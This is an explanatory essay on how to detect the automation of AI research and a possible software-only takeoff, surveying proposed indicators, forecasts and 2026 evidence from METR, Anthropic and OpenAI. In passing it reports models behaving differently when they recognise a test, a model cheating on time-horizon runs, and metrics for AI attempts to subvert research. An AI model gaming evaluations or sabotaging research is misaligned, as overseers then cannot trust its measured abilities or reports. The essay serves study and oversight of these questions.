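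These misses support Yudkowsky's view that nobody can forecast AI with much precision, but they don't show that experts always think it is further away than it is. Most of the forecasts are about test scores, which are easier to predict than a takeoff and far easier to check. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had no clear link to their views on the danger of AI, so a government can't simply pick the best forecasters and adopt their opinion on takeoff.

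### Wrong about the date and caught unprepared

Someone can be wrong about the date of a takeoff without having made a mistake. Suppose a takeoff has a 5% chance of starting in any given year, and nothing anyone can observe changes that chance. The average wait is then twenty years, even on the day before the takeoff starts. An expert who says "about twenty years" every year gives the correct average each time, although the last estimate will look badly wrong afterwards.

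In this example, the chance of a takeoff within five years is 23%, so a government would be wrong to treat an estimate of "about twenty years" as a promise that the next five are safe. Preparing for that 23% chance would let it be ready even if its estimate of the date was badly wrong, while waiting for experts to shorten their estimate would mean waiting until the takeoff starts. The example is too pessimistic if the strength of the feedback loop rises measurably beforehand, since good forecasters would then shorten their estimates as the threshold approached. But those estimates could still be wrong by years, so the plans need to work for a range of dates.

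Early preparation can also fail for simple reasons. The US government set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, when nobody knew whether a chain reaction was possible. In 1941 British scientists sent it reports concluding that an atomic bomb was feasible. The physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States that August to find out why nobody had replied, and discovered that the chairman, Lyman Briggs, had put the reports in his safe without showing them to the rest of the committee.

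## What makes a good indicator, and which ones have been proposed

The kind of alarm Grace suggests needs a sign to trigger it. Researchers have proposed dozens of indicators for AI research, meaning measurable signs whose values should change estimates of how near the threshold is. The earlier an indicator appears, the more ambiguous it tends to be.

### Qualities of a useful sign

A useful indicator is a leading one, meaning that it changes before the thing it points to. AI's scores on programming tests are a leading indicator of automation, because AI has to be able to do a task before a company can hand it over. Layoffs of engineers are a trailing indicator, since they come after the automation.

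A good indicator also has to be measurable. A company can count how many of its code changes a person reviewed, but nobody has a good measure of scientific taste.

An indicator should be hard to game. Companies have reasons to exaggerate automation when they want investors and to play it down when they fear regulation. They can also train a model, deliberately or by accident, on the test questions. An AI system that recognises a test may also behave differently from how it does in real use, so its score can be misleading.

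Finally, the sign should be much more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose someone gives even odds to a fast view, that AI research will soon accelerate by itself, and a slow view, that it will level off. If a sign has a 90% chance of appearing under the fast view and an 80% chance under the slow view, seeing it raises the probability of the fast view from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. If the chances were 60% and 10%, seeing it would raise the probability to 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%.

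If a sign has a 90% chance of appearing when takeoff is near and an 80% chance when it isn't, it would take about fifteen independent signs like it to shift belief as far as one sign with chances of 60% and 10%. Such signs are rarely independent. A model that does well on one programming test usually does well on the others, so five record scores in a month may amount to one piece of evidence.

A sign that everybody expects is more informative when it does not appear than when it does. In the 90-and-80 case, its absence would cut the probability of the fast view from 50% to 33%.

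### Canaries

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI and doubted warnings about superintelligence, published an early list of signs in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020. He called them canaries, after the birds coal miners used to detect bad air. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, *new article from oren etzioni*, lists four: the automatic formulation of learning problems, fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and limited versions of the Turing test such as Winograd schemas. Etzioni thought that AI passing the full Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone, would come too late to serve as a warning.

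AI had arguably passed the Winograd canary before he published, when his own institute scored 90% in July 2019. It has since passed a version of the full Turing test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that when OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a human character, judges in five-minute conversations took it for the real person 73% of the time. AI has partly met the other canaries. Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, but only in certain areas. AI does well on written medical cases, but doctors still treat the patients.

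One proposed indicator is AI's ability to formulate learning problems, which means turning a vague goal into something a machine can learn by choosing the data, the task and the measure of success. AI now does some of this. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to make about a thousand new training environments, far more than he could have made by himself. He was still directing the work, and there is no agreed threshold for when this indicator has been met.

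Of the four indicators, only the automation of AI research bears directly on the feedback loop. Self-driving cars and AI doctors depend heavily on sensors, liability law and public trust, so they could lag well behind AI research or run ahead of it. Someone waiting for them could miss a software-only takeoff.

Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, tried to replace this sort of personal list with a method. They complain that surveys of experts produce dates without showing why the experts disagree or what would change their minds, while projects that track AI progress rarely work out which measures matter most. Their method has three steps:

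1. Experts name the milestones on the way to some event, such as AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.
2. They draw a map of which milestones depend on which others.
3. They pick out the milestones that many others depend on. These are the canaries.

The idea is that some advances allow progress in many fields at once. Cremer and Whittlestone's example is stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network a little at a time and arguably enabled fast progress in recognising images, translating text and transcribing speech.

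In AI research, the method might pick out the ability to judge ideas. An AI that could tell a promising idea from a poor one could choose experiments, divide computing power between projects and check the work of other AI systems. The ability to write faster code for a chip would make far fewer other tasks possible.

Cremer and Whittlestone call their method a prototype. The map depends on what the experts know, and it can't include an ability that nobody has thought of. Even a correct canary is more informative when it is absent than when it appears. For example, people will probably have to stay involved in the research as long as AI can't judge research ideas, but many other obstacles may remain once it can.

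### A ladder of research tasks

The report by Toner and colleagues came out of a private workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. The participants kept misunderstanding one another because they had different models of automation in mind.

In the productivity-multiplier model, AI does a growing share of the research, and the gain over human researchers working alone rises from perhaps 20% to tenfold, then a hundredfold and more. Tasks that are hard to automate slow this only briefly, because faster progress soon overcomes them. In another version of the model, the acceleration fizzles out, as in Forethought's example.

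The Amdahl's law model assumes that AI never takes over certain tasks, such as devising whole research programmes or operating data centres, and that these tasks keep the pace of progress manageable. In the expanding-pie model, progress keeps requiring new kinds of work that AI can't yet do, so people remain central even if progress is very fast.

All these models predict the same thing at first, which is that AI does more of the work each year. To see how far it has got, Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, roughly in order of difficulty:

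1. Software and hardware engineering, such as writing and debugging code, managing computer clusters and designing chips.
2. Conducting experiments, including gathering and analysing the data.
3. Ideation, meaning proposing experiments and working out what the results imply.
4. Strategy and leadership, such as setting a direction and deciding which projects matter most.

When the report came out, several benchmarks existed for engineering and a few for conducting experiments, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for generating ideas or setting strategy. A realistic test of either would need the code, data and records of past experiments from a real research project. Companies keep such records secret, and a model may already have trained on any that are public. Answers are also hard to score, because it may take years to find out whether a research direction is good.

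Full automation requires AI to reach the top of the ladder, and evidence about the upper rungs may arrive only shortly before that happens. As a partial workaround, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one rung to the next. If it took three years to get from engineering to experiments and eighteen months to get from there to ideation, one might expect it to reach strategy within another year. However, this forecast would extrapolate from only two intervals, and people would have to agree on when AI had reached each rung. The top rung could also be much harder than the others.

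Besides the ladder, the report names three broad abilities that AI probably needs before it can automate most research, so they could serve as leading indicators. The first is completing tasks that take people months. The second is handling "messy" tasks, which have vague instructions, depend on a lot of background or on other people, and have no clear measure of success. The third is learning new facts and skills along the way, as people do. Only task length has an established measure, the time horizon.

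The lagging indicators come from inside the companies. One is the ratio of computing power spent on AI-designed experiments to that spent on human-designed ones, which would show how much managers trust AI's judgment. Another is the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. These figures measure real work, so they are harder to dismiss than test scores, but they change only after the automation has happened.

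### Fourteen metrics for companies

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for such signs, most of which only the companies can collect in full. The table groups them by what they mainly measure, though several measure more than one thing.

| What they measure | Metrics | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What AI could do | Scores on research tasks; trials that compare AI, people and mixed teams | Tests are tidier than real research |
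| How much of the research AI does | Staff surveys; AI's part in major decisions; how researchers spend their time; number and performance of researchers; uses of computing power; computing power's share of research spending; lists of what AI may do without approval | Most move only after the change |
| How fast AI is improving | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Larger computers can produce the same fall |
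| Whether people keep control | Staged sabotage to test a company's defences; tests for misbehaviour; defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research | Companies can count only what they detect |

AI's part in major decisions is probably the most informative indicator, because it comes closest to measuring the ladder's top rung. Each time a company launched a large training run or divided its computing power between teams, it would ask the people responsible what AI had contributed. AI might have drafted a memo, or it might have made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged. Someone who believes in the Amdahl's law model should be surprised if such recommendations become common. The answers would be subjective, though, and some researchers might play down AI's part to protect their reputations. The metric also doesn't distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

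*Beyond benchmarks*, by Mogensen and Stockton, reports that Ajeya Cotra has suggested a similar measure for code, the fraction of changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. This is a better sign than the share of code that AI writes, which company leaders like to quote, because if a person still reads every line, the pace of work depends on how fast people read.

Two of the financial metrics are useful mainly as a pair. One is the capital share, the percentage of research spending that goes on computing power. A company that spends $6 billion a year on computing power for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else has a capital share of 75%. The share goes up if AI replaces some of the staff. But it also goes up, to 86%, if the company buys another $6 billion of computing power for a bigger training run, even though AI does no more research than before.

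A breakdown of computing power by use helps distinguish a company that is automating its research from one that is simply getting bigger. The company is probably automating its research if the computing power it uses to run AI systems as its own programmers and researchers grows much faster than the computing power it uses to serve customers. A shift in customer demand could have the same effect, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

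The fall in computing power needed for a given score comes closest to measuring software progress directly. If a result takes half as much computing power this year as it did last year, efficiency has doubled. But Chan, Padarath and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs about thirty times larger. A company that bought more chips but made no new discoveries would therefore appear to have made its software more efficient.

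The number of researchers could easily be a misleading indicator. While some tasks still require people, AI makes each researcher more productive, so companies may want more of them. Hiring could therefore rise until shortly before full automation.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that nearly all of these metrics could fail to detect the speedup that Amdahl's law allows when the last part of research is automated. While people still chose research directions, the metrics could show almost complete automation but little acceleration, which would seem reassuring. If AI then learned to choose directions too, progress could speed up dramatically while the metrics barely changed.

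### Milestones that AI researchers named

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what they expected from automated AI research. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or for nonprofits. The interviewers had invited 182 people, whom they found through papers, workshops and personal contacts. Those who accepted had probably thought about the subject more than most of their colleagues, so counts of their answers don't represent the field. The milestones they named are still useful as a list of what informed people would look for.

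Coding came up most often, in eight interviews. A professor in China said that an AI able to write 10,000 lines of code without an error could rewrite most of PyTorch, a software library that AI researchers use widely. A company researcher chose AI completing tasks that take a person 40 hours as his indicator. He thought this might need another five doublings of the time horizon, which would take 20 months at the four-month doubling time he assumed.

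Five people wanted a demonstration that AI could do a piece of research by itself, even if not reliably. A researcher at a nonprofit would be satisfied if AI trained a seven-billion-parameter model, small by current standards, with very little human help. A doctoral student had a stricter test, in which AI would have to propose a new way of training models after the main training run and show that it worked on a model of about 30 billion parameters.

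Others mentioned a tenfold gain in researchers' productivity, or the point when people can no longer understand how a model works. If companies kept many of their most advanced systems for internal use, a forecaster would take that as a sign of a fast takeoff.

The coding milestones are the easiest to check, but they don't separate the two views well. Seventeen of the 25 expected AI to get good at programming first and gradually become more independent. The disagreement is about what happens next. Fifteen distinguished carrying out experiments from having or judging ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

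A milestone that tests judgment would therefore be more informative. One researcher at a large technology company said he would think an intelligence explosion was closer if models got better at evaluating research ideas, especially in a field whose papers they had not trained on. Models have made some progress on this. In a 2025 experiment cited by Chan, Padarath and colleagues, AI predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. Choosing between two existing ideas is still much easier than setting a laboratory's research direction.

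The forecaster among Field and colleagues' participants pointed out that the more concrete such a milestone is, the less reliably it indicates the intelligence explosion that people are worried about. An AI might write 10,000 perfect lines of code and contribute nothing new to research. But if the threshold is something vaguer, like "autonomous self-improvement", people can argue indefinitely about whether AI has reached it.

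### Growth in computing power as a confounder

A January 2026 LessWrong post, *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff*, addresses the narrower question of what would show that r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. The most direct sign would be that software efficiency at the leading companies took less and less time to double. But growth in computing power, which already distorts the historical estimates of r, could cause the same speed-up.

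Suppose efficiency took twelve months to double last year and eight months this year, making progress 1.5 times as fast, and the company also tripled its computing power for experiments. If computing power has a weight of two-thirds in research, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, tripling it would by itself roughly double the pace. With a weight of one-third, it would multiply the pace by about 1.4. Either way, the extra computing power could account for all or nearly all of the acceleration, and AI's own labour might have added almost nothing.

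The post therefore looks for cases where computing power can't explain the progress. It would count continued acceleration as strong evidence if chip production had neared its limits. This seems right, since the slow view makes that outcome unlikely. But the sign can appear only once growth in chip production has slowed, and companies were still expanding their data centres rapidly in 2026. If a takeoff began during that expansion, the sign would come too late or not at all.

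A randomised trial could provide evidence sooner. A company could give some of its teams the newest AI and others an older version, keep computing budgets equal, and compare the results. Cotra wants companies to run such trials because people are poor judges of their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, AI slowed experienced programmers down although they believed it had sped them up. Even a good trial would measure only one turn of the loop. To estimate r, researchers would still have to work out how much the faster team's discoveries improved the next AI.

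Other signs concern how much computing power research needs. If universities with a few chips, or Chinese companies under export restrictions, keep making large contributions to algorithms, then a shortage of chips may not hold back millions of AI systems doing research. The same would follow if methods developed in small experiments usually worked in large systems. The post notes, however, that leading companies may already have made the same discoveries and kept them secret.

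The paper rates large productivity gains from automated programming as weak evidence that a takeoff is near, because research taste will probably be the main constraint once AI does the coding. Evidence about diminishing returns is also weak before a takeoff, because today's progress is a poor guide to how hard more advanced ideas will be to find.

A commenter on the post doubts that any of these signs would help. He suggests that a software-only takeoff may depend on a mental ability that AI can increase but people hardly can, such as reaching good designs with far fewer experiments. Studying human researchers would then be like studying the years before covid to learn how fast the virus would spread. On this view, if an AI fails to start a takeoff, that shows only that it wasn't capable enough, and the next one might be.

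The post's author replies that AI labour will probably resemble human labour early on, especially while people still manage it, so weak returns now would make a takeoff less likely. This is reasonable for the early stages, but it doesn't rule out the commenter's hidden resource. The author expects reasonably decisive evidence by 2030.

### Evidence that both sides can explain away

Toner and colleagues found that new evidence may not settle the argument even if companies publish it. If the best models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard, for example, someone who expects slow progress can take this as a sign of limited general intelligence. Others who expect fast progress can blame clumsy software and predict that performance will jump once the software improves.

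Evidence that seems to favor a fast takeoff can also be interpreted both ways. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, people who predict a fast takeoff expect this to speed up the automation of the rest. Those who predict a slow one can answer that AI has taken the tasks that are easy to describe and check, so it will only reach the next obstacle sooner.

Both answers are reasonable, and either could be correct. But each camp's view is compatible with almost anything that might happen in the next year or two, so most observations will be ones that one camp considers 90% likely and the other 80% likely, which are only weak evidence for either view.

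The observation most likely to divide them is the effect of more AI labour when the number of people and chips stays the same. Across a whole company, that is close to the definition of the threshold, so it would come late. A smaller version could come earlier. A company could choose one research problem, such as making a small model cheaper to train, fix the staff and the computing power, and let AI do as much of the work as it could. The workshop's models predict different results:

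| Model | Pace of improvement | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity multiplier, explosion | Keeps rising | Shrinks towards nothing |
| Productivity multiplier, fizzle | Rises at first, then falls | Shrinks |
| Amdahl's law | Rises, then levels off | The same few tasks |
| Expanding pie | May rise a great deal | New kinds of task keep appearing |

In the early months all four could look alike. AI may be able to take over all of a small problem years before it can run a whole company's research, so the later part of the curve would appear sooner. But people who expect a slow takeoff could discount rapid progress on a small, well-defined problem by saying that they expected AI to do well there. A levelling-off would be harder for people who expect a fast takeoff to dismiss, because it would show returns falling even under favourable conditions.

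Workshop participants also disagreed about how quickly automated AI research would affect other fields. Some thought that an AI able to do AI research would obviously be good at most other things. Others thought it would need large amounts of data from each new field, or long series of real experiments, before it was much use there. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking how much data AI needs to learn an unfamiliar task. If that amount stayed high while AI took over more of its own development, a takeoff inside a company would probably take time to have effects outside it, and governments could use that delay.

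For any of these tests to change minds, both camps would have to say beforehand what they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute already runs a panel that could record this. The institute asks between 100 and 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters what will happen in AI over the next six months, year and five years. Mogensen and Stockton report that Cotra finds the panel promising because participants also explain the views behind their forecasts, so others can later check whose views led to more accurate forecasts. The questions would need to be ones the two camps answer differently. A forecast that AI will write more code next year wouldn't help, because both camps would make it.

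## What the indicators show in 2026

For most of 2026, AI did a fast-growing share of the work at the companies that build it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether AI progress had sped up as a result. In November, after an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic, METR reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason. If METR is right, AI is already greatly speeding up its own development, although the public evidence suggests that this feedback loop can't yet sustain its own acceleration.

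### How long a task AI can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI's ability to do long tasks. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not the AI.

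A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%.

Estimates of how fast time horizons are growing also differ. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months, which *METR Time Horizons* converts to about 3.3-fold growth a year. METR noted that progress might have been faster in 2024, but it based this on only six data points. In January 2026 it added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Other recent estimates are closer to four months. Over two years, a horizon grows about 11-fold if it doubles every seven months, 64-fold if it doubles every four months, and almost 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

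The same proportional increase in task length is also harder for AI at some lengths than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easy range between 2023 and early 2025, so their time horizons rose faster in those years than their ability did. The fast doubling since then is more impressive because each doubling in the harder range takes a larger gain in ability.

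METR's estimates are least reliable for the longest time horizons. Its task set had few very long tasks, and when an AI completes nearly all the tasks, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. In the spring, METR could say only that the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, and it warned that any value above that was unreliable. In June, its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the figures robust.

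METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks. The results appeared on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but AI does worse when a task requires judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

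Kirgis and colleagues had found a similar weakness in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and METR's November tests covered only public models, which are weaker than the ones companies use internally. But full automation requires judgement, so I would give these failures more weight than another record score in programming.

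Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the broader Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The index has shown little sign of a second acceleration since then. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year.

### How much of the research AI does

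The figures for AI's share of the work have risen much more steeply. Chan and colleagues cite two from Anthropic. AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI also completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Anthropic describes this as work that Claude "leads".

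Neither figure measures how much faster the research went. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Anthropic got the 26% by using its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had led, so the share could rise without any change in the work if newer models rate Claude's part more generously.

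In a September post titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Chan and colleagues write that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can complete in hours or days.

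The companies produced all these numbers themselves, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which is a reason for caution. But both companies also published facts that make their numbers less impressive.

Staff surveys suggest even larger gains. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its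 small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

### Whether progress has sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the pace of progress using Anthropic's data on training, computing power and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR staff reviewed the data and held the interviews between 12 August and 29 October.

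Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). For well-specified tasks in general, METR estimated a speed-up of about two times, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own estimates because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. As late as September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration caused by AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and that the figure for Haiku 5.5 was about 1.7.

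Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. One explanation, which METR lists as a possibility, is that Anthropic was catching up after unusually slow growth between 2023 and 2025, so that a return to the industry's normal pace looked like an acceleration.

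METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. It attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. The two views are partly compatible, because a company can spend more on staff, data and experiments without training its models on more chips. But if that spending explains much of the acceleration, METR's 80% is too high.

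Outsiders can't settle how much AI has accelerated research at Anthropic, because the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI is speeding up the research. It seems likely to me that Anthropic's research has accelerated. It's plausible that AI caused most of the acceleration, but for now the public has to rely on METR's judgment about that.

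Evidence of a takeoff could also arrive too late to give much warning. METR dates the change to October 2025 and published its estimate 13 months later. In Chan and colleagues' example of a takeoff, progress reaches ten times its original pace after about a year and a half.

### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam thinks benchmarks are badly misleading about how useful AI is in research. He relies on records OpenAI published in September and updated in November, which show how often its AI succeeded on real internal tasks of different lengths. Google DeepMind has published a similar chart for a single period.

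At an 80% success rate, Naam puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

Part of this gap comes from how METR times people. Its testers are skilled but new to the task, and a specialist who knows the work can be up to ten times as fast. Even if that accounts for a factor of ten, AI still does three or four times worse on real tasks than the benchmarks imply. OpenAI can claim an AI research intern that handles tasks of several days partly because people step in when it gets stuck.

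Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. A constant 33-fold gap between the two would put the real-task horizon only about five doublings behind, or 20 months at four months per doubling, but a widening gap could delay it much longer.

However, the success rate may be growing slowly because researchers give AI harder problems as it improves, including harder ones of the same length. The rate could then stay flat even while the AI's ability rises. OpenAI could test this by giving its newest system the tasks from January, which would show whether the AI or the mix of tasks had changed.

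### Why use can soar while the pace barely moves

AI's share of the code can grow a lot before anyone sees an effect on progress. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time writing code, and AI takes over 80% of that work. They save 32% of their time and work about 1.5 times as fast. But research also needs computing power for experiments, and AI progress also comes from training on more chips, so overall progress may be only about 10% faster. That would be very hard to detect in benchmark scores.

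In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works through those steps in reverse. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important in finding better software. Under this assumption, software progress speeds up by the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers have to work four times as fast to double the pace of software progress. The last column of the table also relies on the assumption that half of overall AI progress comes from software and that the other half, which comes from more computing power, continues at its old pace.

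| Speed-up in researchers' work | Speed-up in software progress | Speed-up in overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 5.5 times |

Cotra concludes that if AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up the researchers' work much more than twofold. She estimates a speedup of 4 to 9 times at the start of the acceleration. Her estimate for today is higher, about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and leaves ones that take more work. She stresses that this is very uncertain. The figure for today is close to the 12-fold gain that employees reported, but the agreement means little if the polls are as weak as METR thinks.

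The same arithmetic explains why the two camps read the evidence differently. People who expect a fast takeoff see a doubled pace as a sign that research labour has already grown by much more than that, while people who expect a slow one see that even a tenfold gain in labour has only doubled the pace, and that the next doubling would take far more.

### How far away the threshold is

Cunningham and colleagues try to calculate the distance to the threshold. They estimate the strength of the feedback loop by multiplying three numbers:

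1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
2. The percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable.
3. The percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its software becomes 1% more efficient.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if the product is above 1. Research effort here combines human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research.

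The return to research can double depending on which published estimate of software progress is used. Estimates put growth in staff at two- to threefold a year and growth in the stock of chips at about 3.3-fold. If staff grow 2.5-fold and make up a third of research spending, total research effort roughly triples each year. This leaves out AI systems that do research, because there are no data on what companies spend on running them. If software efficiency also triples each year, as the lower estimates suggest, the return is about 1. If it rises tenfold, as the highest estimate suggests, the return is about 2.1. Doubling the return also doubles the strength of the whole loop unless one of the other numbers changes to compensate.

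Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate in September was about 0.6 and apparently rising, so not yet enough to sustain an acceleration.

METR's finding of a doubled pace is compatible with this. At a strength of 0.5, each gain in software eventually grows to twice its original size. If a company keeps adding chips and staff at a steady rate, a loop of that strength can speed up its software progress until it is twice as fast as it would be without the loop, but no faster. At 0.6, software would end up improving 2.5 times as fast, which is at the low end of what Cotra thinks is necessary to double Anthropic's overall pace. Inferring the loop's strength from the present pace assumes that the loop has already had its full effect. If the effect is still building, the loop is stronger than the present pace suggests.

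The staff polls allow another rough check. Anthropic's employees reported that their productivity gain doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model. If the two models were five points apart on the Epoch index, the gain would have grown by 15% per point, which is Cunningham and colleagues' threshold. If they were eight points apart, it would have grown by 9% per point, which matches their estimate of the actual rate. The polls are too weak to show which figure is right, but the example shows that a small error could put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

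Chan and colleagues made much the same judgement in the same month. The agreement between the two groups is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both use the same small set of models and data, and Chan commented on Cunningham's paper.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe how an acceleration could be real but narrow. AI might get rapidly better at tasks with a clear measure of success, such as making an algorithm more efficient, while its wider usefulness grows much more slowly. This would fit METR's results, since Anthropic's index consists largely of tasks whose answers are easy to check. It fits Naam's data less well. The tasks he examined are AI companies' own work, so if AI is improving slowly at them, the loop itself may be weaker than the benchmarks suggest.

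Mowshowitz takes the fast view, writing that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself, with no clear bottleneck. METR found no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in that conclusion and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

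The two views predict different things for 2027. Anthropic's pace should level off at some multiple of its earlier level if the loop stays below the threshold, but keep rising if the loop is above it, even without faster growth in chips or staff. METR mentions signs that some growth rates at Anthropic have recently risen further, which would support the fast view, but a few months of data can't distinguish a lasting acceleration from a temporary one.

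## Who would see the signs first, and who would have to be told

Anthropic's staff will probably learn months before anyone else whether their research keeps speeding up in 2027. Employees of an AI company use its new systems first, and only the company has full records of how it divides its computing power, which decisions it leaves to AI and how fast its software improves. So a takeoff could be obvious to a few thousand employees and still surprise everyone else.

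### Acceleration in secret

Toner and colleagues describe a scenario in which AI research speeds up enormously inside the companies, with few effects visible to outsiders, until the resulting systems start operating in the outside world and suddenly have a very large impact. Participants in the CSET workshop disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and that preparation should start now.

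In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra explains how a company could keep its progress secret and still compete. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company is so far ahead that it keeps its best systems for its own use and sells products only slightly better than its competitors', so its customers see ordinary progress.

Even a company with nothing to hide could leave the public far behind. If it always releases a system three months after its own researchers start using it, the public is now three months of progress behind. If AI research went ten times faster, the same delay would put the public behind by two and a half years of progress at today's pace. People who rely on openly available models would be further behind, because these trail the best closed models by about four months, according to an estimate cited by Chan and colleagues.

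The systems a company uses internally can also do more than the ones it releases. Kwon and Casper note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and can let AI read private code, change experimental code and start training runs. Someone who tests only the public product may learn little about such a system. Nobody outside the companies knows how large the gap between internal and public systems is, and the Anthropic staff polls are too weak to show it.

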